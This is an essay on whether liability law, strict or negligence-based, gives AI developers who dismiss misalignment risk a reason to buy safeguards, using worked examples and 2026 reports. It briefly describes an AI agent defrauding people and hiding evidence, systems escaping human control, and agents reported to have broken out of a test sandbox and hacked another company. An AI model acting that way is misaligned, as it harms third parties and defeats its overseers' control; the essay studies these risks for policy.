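# Liability law as an incentive for AI developers who dismiss misalignment risk

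## How liability is meant to make a company careful

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they expect to pay for. Some legal scholars, and lately some senior American officials, want to use this incentive to keep developers of artificial intelligence (AI) careful. But the incentive depends on how much a company expects to pay. A dismissive developer, one that sincerely puts the chance of serious harm from a misbehaving AI system near zero, expects to pay almost nothing, so the threat of damages may not change its plans even if it would make a worried company more careful.

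### The legal terms

Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and collect money. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives a car accident, a punch in the face and a keyed car as everyday examples. American tort law comes mostly from judges deciding cases, and each state has its own version, though legislatures can change it. It applies to AI even without an AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including AI developers, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

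Failing in that duty is negligence. A negligent defendant pays for harm caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken; a defendant who took enough care pays nothing, however bad the accident. To decide how much care was enough, courts look at expert opinion, earlier cases, safety statutes and the customs of the industry. Judge Learned Hand once wrote the test as a formula, which Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, restates: a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was less than P times L, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. (Where a precaution removes only part of the risk, the comparison is with the part it removes.)

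Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The standard examples are explosives and wild animals, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses both. If rubble from a neighbor's blasting hits you, or the neighbor's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbor pays, even if the tiger's cage was well built. Courts apply this rule to only a few activities, and they generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks the requirement that it be uncommon is an error.

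A defendant who loses must pay compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Sometimes a court adds punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter others. Existing law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* considers poorly suited to the dangers of advanced AI.

### Misalignment, and who gets hurt

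An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user did not ask for fraud, and even a careful user might never have found out about it. Misuse is different because the system does what its user wants, as when a criminal asks for a computer worm and gets one. Misaligned behavior could be as minor as one dishonest email, but Weil's larger worry is a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Estimates of how likely that is rest far more on judgment than on accident records, so a developer can sincerely believe it will basically never happen.

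Developers have a commercial reason to avoid harming their customers, even without the threat of a lawsuit. A user whose AI agent loses their money can complain, demand a refund or switch to a competitor. Weil grants that this pressure is imperfect, since some harms are hard to detect and switching can be difficult. The people who received the phishing emails have no such leverage because they never bought anything from the developer. The developer pays for harm to these third parties mainly when a court orders it to, so the design of the liability rule matters most for this kind of harm.

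### The sum a company does

The basic rule is short: a company buys a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the expected damages it saves. Expected damages are the payment multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of having to pay $100,000, in Shavell's illustration, counts the same as a certain bill for $10,000. (This supposes a company that is neutral about risk. One that feared large losses would give the gamble more weight.)

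In Shavell's example, an accident would cause a loss of 100, and the injurer can choose between three levels of care. The last two columns show the injurer's total cost (care plus expected damages) under each rule.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
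| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

With no liability, the injurer pays only for care, so it takes none. Strict liability makes it pay for the losses as well, so moderate care becomes its cheapest choice, at a total of 13. Negligence has the same effect if the courts treat moderate care as the reasonable level, because an injurer who takes it owes nothing and its total falls to 3. High care would prevent a few more accidents, but it costs 3 more and reduces losses by only 2. The goal in this kind of analysis is the lowest combined cost of accidents and precautions, which usually means some accidents still happen.

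Now put an AI developer in the injurer's place. It is about to release a system, and there is a 2% chance that misalignment will cause $10 billion of harm to third parties. A safeguard costing $50 million would cut that chance to 0.5%. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

- Without the safeguard, expected damages are 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million.
- With it, they are 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million.
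- The safeguard therefore saves 1.5% of $10 billion, or $150 million, for $50 million.

If a safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the expected harm from a developer's AI from $200 million to $50 million, the developer should buy it under either liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, so the safeguard lowers its expected costs from $200 million to $100 million. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Skipping the safeguard would be negligent under Hand's formula, because the safeguard costs less than the $150 million of harm it prevents. By spending $50 million on it, the developer avoids an expected bill of $200 million.

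This works only if victims can prove what caused their losses, courts award the full amount, the company has $10 billion to pay with, and the developer believes the percentages.

### Whose probability it is

Shavell's table has one column for the chance of an accident, and the injurer, the court and the economist all use it. That is a reasonable simplification for dog bites, but it leaves out the hard part of misalignment, which is that no agreed figure exists and the company uses its own estimate.

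Suppose the developer believes both chances are a tenth of the figures above. Its belief factor, which is its own probability estimate divided by the best outside estimate, is then 0.1. It now expects the safeguard to cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.05%, saving it 0.15% of $10 billion, or $15 million, so it will not spend $50 million on the safeguard. Third parties still face an expected loss of $200 million, which the safeguard would have reduced to $50 million.

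If a developer believes the probability of an accident is zero, its expected damages are zero whether the threatened amount is $10 billion or $10 trillion, so a larger threat gives it no more reason to be careful. Switching between strict liability and negligence does not by itself change this, since under either rule the developer pays only after an accident that it does not expect to have.

One of the main arguments for liability, made by Weil, is that it works despite deep disagreement about how large the risks of AI are. Safety regulation needs lawmakers to agree on the danger in advance, whereas a court can wait for an actual injury and make the responsible company pay for it. That seems right about legislators, and it is a real advantage. But someone still has to estimate the risk while there is time to buy safeguards, and liability leaves that job to the developer. Weil's argument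 is strongest where the developer knows its systems best and judges them honestly and accurately. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk may well be knowledgeable and honest, but it still underestimates the risk.

### Care, and the decision to release at all

Besides choosing how carefully to release its system, the developer chooses whether to build or release it at all. Economists call the first choice the level of care and the second the level of activity. For a driver, the level of care is how carefully they drive, and the level of activity is how many miles they drive.

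Negligence law mostly ignores whether a risky activity was worth doing. Weil points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drinking or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little those techniques can guarantee. Shavell suggests that courts avoid the broader question because of the information they would need to answer it.

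In the running example, the system still has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion harm with the safeguard in place, which is an expected loss of $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss as well as the $50 million cost of the safeguard, so it releases the system only if it expects to earn more than $100 million. Under negligence, a developer that has installed the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the harm, so it releases the system if it expects to earn more than $50 million. A release that would earn $80 million therefore goes ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. If $80 million is a fair measure of what the release is worth to the world, it should not go ahead, because its total expected cost is $100 million.

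For most activities the gap is small. Shavell's examples of activities that are harmless even in excess are mowing the lawn and walking a friendly dog. The gap grows with the danger that remains after everyone has been careful, so it is larger for his contrasting examples, blasting and keeping vicious dogs. Frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) resembles blasting in this respect if Weil is right that current alignment techniques are imperfect and do not readily carry over to more powerful systems.

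Disbelief also distorts the decision to release a system. A developer who puts the probability of harm at a tenth of its true value skips the safeguard and, even under strict liability, expects to pay only $20 million for releasing the system without it. The developer therefore considers any release that earns more than $20 million worthwhile, although the expected harm is $200 million. Strict liability was supposed to be the rule that got this decision right, but it does so only for a company whose estimate is roughly accurate.

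### The case for liability in place of regulation

In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still chairs the President's council of science advisers, were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress that the way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He had already refused the AI companies a "liability shield", in remarks that Pringle (2026) collected in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability"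 (Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*).

Product liability, the branch of law that deals with injuries from defective products, may not fit AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law in 2024 on whether software counts as a product, and the usual answer seemed to be no unless the software came inside a physical object. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic". This is a deeper problem for his position, because the threat of damages will have the least effect on developers who agree with him.

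In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but that this is no argument against safety rules. He says commercial aviation has both and needs both. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley had asked him why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit is powerful long before any verdict, which is true for a company that expects to be sued.

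Legal scholars who favor a large role for tort law mostly agree with Marcus on this point. Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law a complement to regulation and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, but concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that the country urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs. He describes the existing rules as "anemic", which for now leaves tort law as the main legal check on AI developers.

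## Establishing what the developer disbelieves, and who in the company decides

Under strict liability, a developer buys the $50 million safeguard only if its belief factor is at least one third, because the safeguard actually saves $150 million. So liability can fail even with a developer that thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size. But two developers with the same low estimate can have different reasons for it, and those reasons affect how they respond to the threat of damages.

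### Four kinds of dismissal

Suppose the system also carries a smaller hazard, a 50% chance of an incident costing $20 million, and the safeguard would cut that chance to 25%. This raises the safeguard's true expected saving by $5 million, to $155 million. Developers with different beliefs would estimate that saving very differently.

| What the developer believes | What it thinks the $50 million safeguard saves |
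|---|---|
| Misaligned systems will do no harm | $0 |
| There will be small incidents but no catastrophe | $5 million |
| The risk is real, but its own system is ten times safer than outsiders think | $15.5 million |
| The risk is real, though it says otherwise in public | $155 million |

Liability does not give a developer any reason to be more careful if it expects no harm at all, at least until a first bill contradicts that expectation.

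A developer that expects only small incidents responds to liability by preventing those incidents. It will not pay $50 million for a precaution that it expects to save only $5 million, but it will pay $1 million for a patch that stops the small incidents and leaves a catastrophe as likely as before. It may look careful from outside because it fixes everything that goes wrong.

A developer that trusts its own system can sincerely campaign for tough liability rules, since it expects its competitors to be the ones who pay damages. Its speeches about the dangers of AI are therefore almost no evidence of whether it will buy the safeguard.

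A developer that only pretends to dismiss misalignment risk still privately counts the full $155 million and buys the safeguard. Its denial is meant for regulators, customers or a future jury.

### What would tell them apart

Public statements are poor evidence of what a developer believes, because people have motives both to exaggerate the risk and to deny it. Talking Points Memo describes a faction in the technology industry that regards talk of extinction as "basically a ruse" to help companies like Anthropic lock in their dominance. A company that denies the risk may want fewer rules and calmer customers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces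 the post). This is one former employee's account, though internal messages could confirm it.

Narrower questions help. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of forecasters about a smaller-scale AI harm event separately from larger ones, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. A developer could answer the same two questions about its own system and about its competitors' systems. Recording those four numbers before release would distinguish between the first three beliefs in the table.

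One way to test whether a developer is lying about its beliefs is to ask what it would charge to promise, in a contract, to pay for the $10 billion harm if it happened. Without the safeguard, a developer that believes the 2% figure would want at least $200 million. One with a belief factor of 0.1 would want $20 million, and one that expects no harm should charge nothing. A company that calls the danger science fiction but refuses to cover it at any price probably believes in the risk more than it admits. The test is imperfect because lawyers may refuse for fear of unfounded claims, and a company with little money can charge little for a promise it could never keep.

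A company's actions are better evidence of what it believes than its statements, especially when those actions require a sacrifice. OpenAI held back a more powerful model in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Eastland (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that his company had delayed one too. A delay costs money, so a company that expected no harm would have little reason to accept it. Repairs after an incident are also evidence, because a developer that blames its test environment will fix that environment, while one that blames the model will also change how it trains the model.

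### Stated beliefs in 2025 and 2026

Yann LeCun is the clearest public example of someone who expects incidents but no catastrophe. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding his own company, AMI Labs. In an October 2026 interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed the year's rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test their systems.

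LeCun went further in Seoul on October 12, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site. He called an AI takeover science fiction because today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for a superhuman one to appear suddenly. He added that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided proper safety standards are in place. Jets are safe because manufacturers and regulators spend heavily on safety, so a developer who took the comparison seriously might spend quite a lot on safeguards.

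Someone can oppose a slowdown without dismissing the risk. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in September 2026 that the industry should "run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A person could hold that view and still think the danger is considerable, if they feared that a rival would develop the technology first.

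The heads of the two best-known American AI companies say the opposite of LeCun. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as Eastland reported. Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic puts it above 10% within ten years.

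So it is hard to find anyone at the top of those two companies who flatly denies the risk. Their leaders could still trust their own systems too much, and a general warning about AI is no evidence against that. A developer can also believe in the risk and race anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, complained to Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing themselves amounts to "don't speed up a lot".

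### What surveys of researchers measure

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates. In one version of the question, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Critics objected to the survey's phrasing of the question, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

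*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and disagreement. Its survey asked 4,260 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% who named malicious use. Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

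The two results are compatible. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud, which they expect to see this year. The 3% figure comes from a survey run in June and July 2024, long before agents started breaking out of tests. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed it, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so it is weak evidence of what the people who approve releases at AI companies believe.

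Company researchers may be less dismissive than academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company staff. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and it was hand-picked. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though this policy preference can't be converted into a probability.

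The surveys don't provide the "best outside estimate" required for the belief factor, because extinction at some unspecified date is a much larger and vaguer event than a $10 billion harm from one release, and some routes to extinction involve misuse instead of misalignment. But the surveys make it hard to defend a near-zero estimate as the ordinary expert view.

### Whether the incidents changed minds

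The clearest reported change of mind after the summer of 2026 came from Paul Christiano, who was already worried. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has worked on alignment for years, so this is more a change in how soon he expects trouble than in whether he expects it. LeCun gave his sandbox explanation after OpenAI's agents had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, and the incident did not change his view.

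Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this. Evidence should shift belief between two views only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. A person who expects small incidents but no catastrophe would consider a sandbox escape about as likely as a person who fears the worst would, so an escape gives the first person little reason to switch. An escape does prove wrong a developer that expected no harm at all, but that developer can retreat to expecting small incidents. In the table above, that change raises the perceived value of the safeguard from nothing to $5 million, still far below its price.

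### Why capable people round the risk down

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gathers the psychological research on rare disasters and applies it to AI developers. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, and he recommends a form of compulsory insurance, so his conclusion suits his employer, though the company did not fund the article. Most of the psychological research is much older than the AI industry.

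People handle very small probabilities badly. Prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of how people choose between gambles, says that people either round them down to zero or greatly overweight them. One explanation is that people sort chances into coarse categories such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". Worry helps determine which category they use. Research on insurance buyers, including Dutch homeowners considering flood cover, links worry to a lower threshold for taking a small risk seriously. A 2% risk spread over ten years is about 0.2% a year, which an unworried person could easily dismiss as something that won't happen.

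An optimist, in Trout's sense, estimates the average risk correctly but believes their own risk is below it. A developer who accepts that AI is dangerous but trusts its own system fits this description. Overconfidence is the special case in which people overrate their own skill, knowledge or prospects. Myopia, as the literature uses the term, is an underestimate of the average risk itself, along with a preference for short-term benefits.

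People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic). When Trout wrote, the AI industry had not yet had a major accident to recall.

Most of these studies looked at consumers, or did not separate consumers from firms. For firms, Trout relies mainly on Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem's *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018), a book on how companies cope with disruption, and concludes that managers show the same biases. He makes an exception for older firms in mature industries that have already seen a catastrophe, which tend to manage rare risks better. Other findings about consumers may not apply to firms. Some consumers overinsure against small, frequent losses. There is no sign that firms do, though few people have looked. Overconfident consumers tend to go without insurance while anxious ones buy it, and nobody knows whether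 companies divide the same way.

The evidence on startup founders is more relevant. Trout cites reviews by Thomas Astebro and colleagues (2014) and by Sari Pekkala Kerr and colleagues (2018) for the claim that founders are unusually optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk. He blames this partly on venture capital, which makes its money from a few enormous successes and so rewards long shots. Given what Amodei and Altman say in public, overconfident founders at the largest AI companies seem more likely to trust their own work too much than to deny the risk. Trout imagines such a founder, an idealist who believes he has solved alignment, dismisses the few outsiders who can see what he is doing, and releases the system.

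### The winner's curse

Trout argues that the fastest developer in the race to build the most powerful AI agents is likely also the one who most underestimates the danger, because the race is subject to what economists call the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field, every bidder estimates how much oil is there, and the highest bidder is probably the one who overestimated it most.

Suppose five developers make honest estimates of the 2% risk and arrive at 0.4%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.6%. Their average is right. The safeguard removes three quarters of the risk, so it is worth $50 million to any developer that puts the risk above about 0.67%, and four of the five buy it. The developer that estimated 0.4% saves the money and whatever time the safeguard would have taken, and releases first. This leader has a belief factor of 0.2 even though none of the five is biased.

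This depends on safeguards taking time and on the developers being otherwise well matched. A company might lead simply because it has more computing power. Bidders who understand the winner's curse can also correct for it, and a developer far ahead of its rivals could take its lead as a sign that it has missed something. Developers would learn from frequent accidents that their risk estimates were too low, but if the danger is a catastrophe that happens at most once, a low estimate can go uncorrected until the catastrophe occurs.

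The problem gets worse with more developers, even if all of them mean well. If each has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk enough to skip the safeguard, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one skips it is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. But developers share methods and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably not independent, and they could all be wrong together.

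### Whose belief governs

Liability can still influence a company whose founder dismisses the risk, through people around the founder who expect to be sued. Suppose the founder's belief factor is 0.1, the board's is 1, and the company acts on a weighted average of the two. The board needs only about 26% of the weight to raise the average to one third, the level at which the company buys the safeguard. If the founder can overrule everyone, the board's weight is zero.

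Directors have the most formal power, since they can refuse to approve a release or dismiss the chief executive. But shareholders elect directors, and at some companies a founder holds special shares that carry most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Such a founder can remove a director who insists on an expensive safeguard the founder doesn't want. Directors also fear lawsuits less than they otherwise would, because companies buy insurance for them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers often fail to take steps that would meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

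Below the board, even managers who believe the outside estimate may reject the safeguard because they don't expect to stay long enough to see most of its benefit. If the 2% risk is spread evenly over ten years and a manager expects to stay for three, the safeguard saves 0.45% of $10 billion, or $45 million, in that time, which is less than it costs. A manager who counts only losses during their own tenure will leave it out. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer's general point that people hold management positions for a few years at a time, while investors want results every quarter.

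A company's lawyers don't have to believe in misalignment to worry that the company will be sued over it. Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. Such warnings protect a company from later claims by shareholders, so they may reflect legal caution more than the founders' beliefs. A lawyer's job is to reduce what the company pays, which is not the same as reducing accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study of cybersecurity Trout cites, found that insurers hired lawyers who helped firms hide damaging information, which lowered the firms' liability but raised the risk of harm.

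Lenders have reason to be cautious, because they get none of the profit from a gamble that succeeds and can lose their loan if it fails. But their influence depends on how much the company borrows, and a lender with a claim on buildings or chips can recover money even after a disaster.

Shareholders are less reliable allies. A venture fund that has put $100 million into a developer loses at most $100 million, whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 billion, and it holds many such investments. Investors who press for quick profits may make safety worse. Trout cites studies, including one of airlines, that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin profit margins, but he notes that several mechanisms could explain this. Public shareholders may be more patient. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delayed release, but they were recovering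 from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approve of delay.

Business customers can make demands before they sign a contract. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over AI output, which suggests that customers' fear of lawsuits can influence a developer. But customers could easily imagine a legal bill for copyright, whereas misalignment is much harder for them to assess because the systems are complex, change quickly and are trained on undisclosed data. Customers will also press hardest about harm to themselves. And a contract that moves the cost of a lawsuit from buyer to developer gives the developer no incentive if it thinks the lawsuit will never come.

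That leaves the staff, who are hard to replace and may believe in the risk even where the founder does not. The 1,100 signatures in July show that many are willing to say so, but they may have less influence inside the companies than one would expect from their number. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in videos released in September that their labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said it had been getting harder to shape the technology's direction. When worried employees resign, as Coxon did, they warn the public, but they also leave the decision to colleagues who may be less worried.

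## Choosing between strict liability and negligence

A worried board or lender can raise the risk estimate a company acts on. How far the estimate has to rise to change the company's behavior depends on the liability rule.

The belief factor, q, is 1 for a developer with accurate beliefs and 0 for one that dismisses the danger completely. The simplest assumption is that the developer multiplies every probability in the running example by q. It then puts the chance of the $10 billion harm at q × 2% without the safeguard and q × 0.5% with it.

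### Two thresholds

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay q × $200 million without the safeguard, and $50 million plus q × $50 million with it. Buying the safeguard makes sense only if q × $150 million is more than $50 million, which means q must be above the one-third threshold mentioned earlier.

Suppose that, under negligence, courts treat this safeguard as reasonable care and a developer who has it owes nothing. The developer then compares the safeguard's certain cost of $50 million with an expected liability of q × $200 million, so it will buy the safeguard only if q exceeds one quarter.

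| Belief factor (q) | Perceived saving under strict liability | Perceived saving under negligence | Does it buy the $50 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $200 million | Under both rules |
| 0.5 | $75 million | $100 million | Under both rules |
| 0.3 | $45 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| 0.1 | $15 million | $20 million | Under neither |
| 0.001 | $150,000 | $200,000 | Under neither |

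Negligence works better than strict liability when developers are moderately optimistic about the risk, because the same $50 million spent on the safeguard reduces their liability more. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard owes nothing, while one that falls short is liable for the entire loss. Under strict liability, a developer that buys the safeguard still pays for the 0.5% risk that remains.

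For a developer with q = 0.001, switching rules changes the perceived value of the safeguard by $50,000, a thousandth of its price. That effect is too small to give a legislature a reason to choose one rule over the other.

Ordinary optimism may be much milder than this. In a 1998 experiment, Neil Weinstein and colleagues told homeowners that 73% of houses in their area had high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, and the homeowners put the chance for their own homes at 54%. Parisi and Luppi cite the experiment in *Más allá de la Responsabilidad* (the Spanish translation of *Beyond Liability*) to show that optimism persists even when people have accurate information. Dividing 54 by 73 gives a q of about 0.74, and either rule would work at that value. But radon was a common hazard that people could measure, and misalignment leaves far more room to underestimate the risk.

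### What the lower threshold depends on

The one-quarter threshold assumes that a developer without the safeguard is sure to lose in court. If it gives victims only a probability P of proving negligence after an accident, it expects to pay P × q × $200 million, and q must exceed 1/(4P). At P = 75%, that comes to one third, the same as under strict liability. At 50% it is one half. At 25%, even a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs has no reason to buy the safeguard. So negligence is the better rule for this purchase only if the developer thinks victims would win more than three quarters of the time. (This assumes that strict liability suits always succeed, which is generous to strict liability.)

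The effect of negligence also depends on how the developer expects the court to estimate the risk. At q = 0.3, the developer thinks the safeguard would prevent $45 million of expected harm for $50 million, so by its own figures, skipping the safeguard is reasonable under Hand's formula. It buys the safeguard under negligence only if it expects the court to use the outsiders' figures instead. A developer that is sure it is right, and sure a jury will come to agree, has no reason to buy it. A statute or regulation that named the safeguard in advance would help, because the developer would know what was required even if it disagreed.

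A victim who sues for negligence normally also has to prove causation, meaning that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. The $50 million safeguard prevents three quarters of the accidents, so a victim can pass that test without more specific evidence, and a developer that skipped the safeguard pays in full. A weaker safeguard might cost $10 million and cut the risk from 2% to 1.8%. Skipping it is negligent, because it prevents $20 million of expected harm. But it would have stopped only one accident in ten, so a victim probably couldn't show that it would have stopped theirs. Negligence then gives the developer no reason to buy the weaker safeguard, whereas strict liability gives a reason to any developer with q above one half.

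Negligence works best when one identifiable precaution would prevent most accidents, but an AI developer may rely on many partial safeguards, none of which does so by itself.

### Models of injurers who misjudge the risk

Strict liability and negligence led to the same level of care in Shavell's table partly because he assumed that everyone knew the true probabilities. Several economists and legal scholars have dropped that assumption, and their conclusions differ mostly because they replaced it with different ones.

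According to Parisi and Luppi, Eric Posner's 2003 article on probability errors links optimism to too little care and therefore more accidents. An optimist may think that an accident won't happen, or that a small precaution reduces its probability to zero. A single belief factor doesn't capture the second mistake. A developer could correctly estimate the risk at 2% but believe that a $1 million patch eliminates it. Under either rule, it would buy the patch but see no value in the $50 million safeguard, because it would expect no accident and therefore no liability.

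Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, studies accidents where only the injurer's precautions matter and the injurer is unsure of the probabilities. He represents the injurer's beliefs with a "neoadditive capacity", which in effect takes a weighted average of an ordinary probability estimate and the best and worst possible outcomes. An optimist gives more weight to the best outcome. Teitelbaum finds that an optimistic injurer generally takes less care as ambiguity grows, while a pessimistic one takes more. Neither strict liability nor negligence is efficient in general, but his results suggest that negligence is more robust to ambiguity.

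The running example shows why that is plausible. Suppose a developer gives a weight of δ to the best outcome, no harm, and the rest to the outside estimate, so that its belief factor is 1 − δ. It stops buying the safeguard when δ exceeds two thirds under strict liability, but only when δ exceeds three quarters under negligence. Negligence therefore works for a somewhat more optimistic developer, but one that gives 99% of the weight to the best outcome is far above both thresholds and would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

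Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, also favor negligence when the probabilities are unknown. In their model, the injurer and the victim each choose a level of care that a court can observe and another action that it can't. They propose negligence with punitive damages, which gets both choices right. For an AI developer, the observable choice might be whether to run a required test, and the unobservable one might be how hard its staff look for bad behavior. In the running example, doubling the damages for negligence would lower the threshold from one quarter to one eighth.

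*Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (Mondello, 2013) models injurers who form beliefs about the expected cost of a major accident. When the court and the regulator agree with each other, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care, but that level is never the best one.

Parisi and Luppi find a similar tie between the rules, using a different argument. They consider a driver and a pedestrian who both underestimate the danger and each believe they have taken reasonable care given the risk they perceive. In their numerical example, the driver chooses a care level of 0.0625 (in arbitrary units) under both strict liability and simple negligence. The legal standard doesn't raise the driver's care because he thinks he has already met it. This is the weak point in the case for negligence, and it applies to a developer who thinks its existing tests are sufficient.

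Courts could forgive optimism by requiring only the care that a person with average bias would have taken. Using the average instead of each defendant's own beliefs prevents defendants from using exceptional optimism as a defense. In the driver and pedestrian example, the driver's care falls to 0.039 under simple negligence, but the pedestrian, who can no longer count on compensation, increases their own care from 0 to 0.048. *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* (Luppi and Parisi, 2016) develops the idea in a formal model and concludes that forgiveness may often be the best correction.

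This shouldn't be carried over to misalignment. A pedestrian can wait on the curb, but someone who has never dealt with the developer can do little about an agent that breaks into their bank. If victims can't take more care, forgiving the developer only lowers the standard of care. *The Limits of Behavioral Economics in Tort Law* draws a similar distinction. It argues that punitive damages can correct irrational injurers if the injurers are systematically biased, the standard of care can be put in numbers, and victims can't meaningfully protect themselves. Otherwise, it argues, the law should presume that people are rational. The condition about victims mostly holds for third parties harmed by AI. The numerical standard is the difficult condition, because there is no agreed measure of how much alignment work is enough.

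### A model that favors strict liability for optimists

*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni 2024) recommends strict liability for optimistic injurers, with damages larger than the harm. Its analysis of behavior is consistent with the thresholds above, although the recommendation seems to conflict with them.

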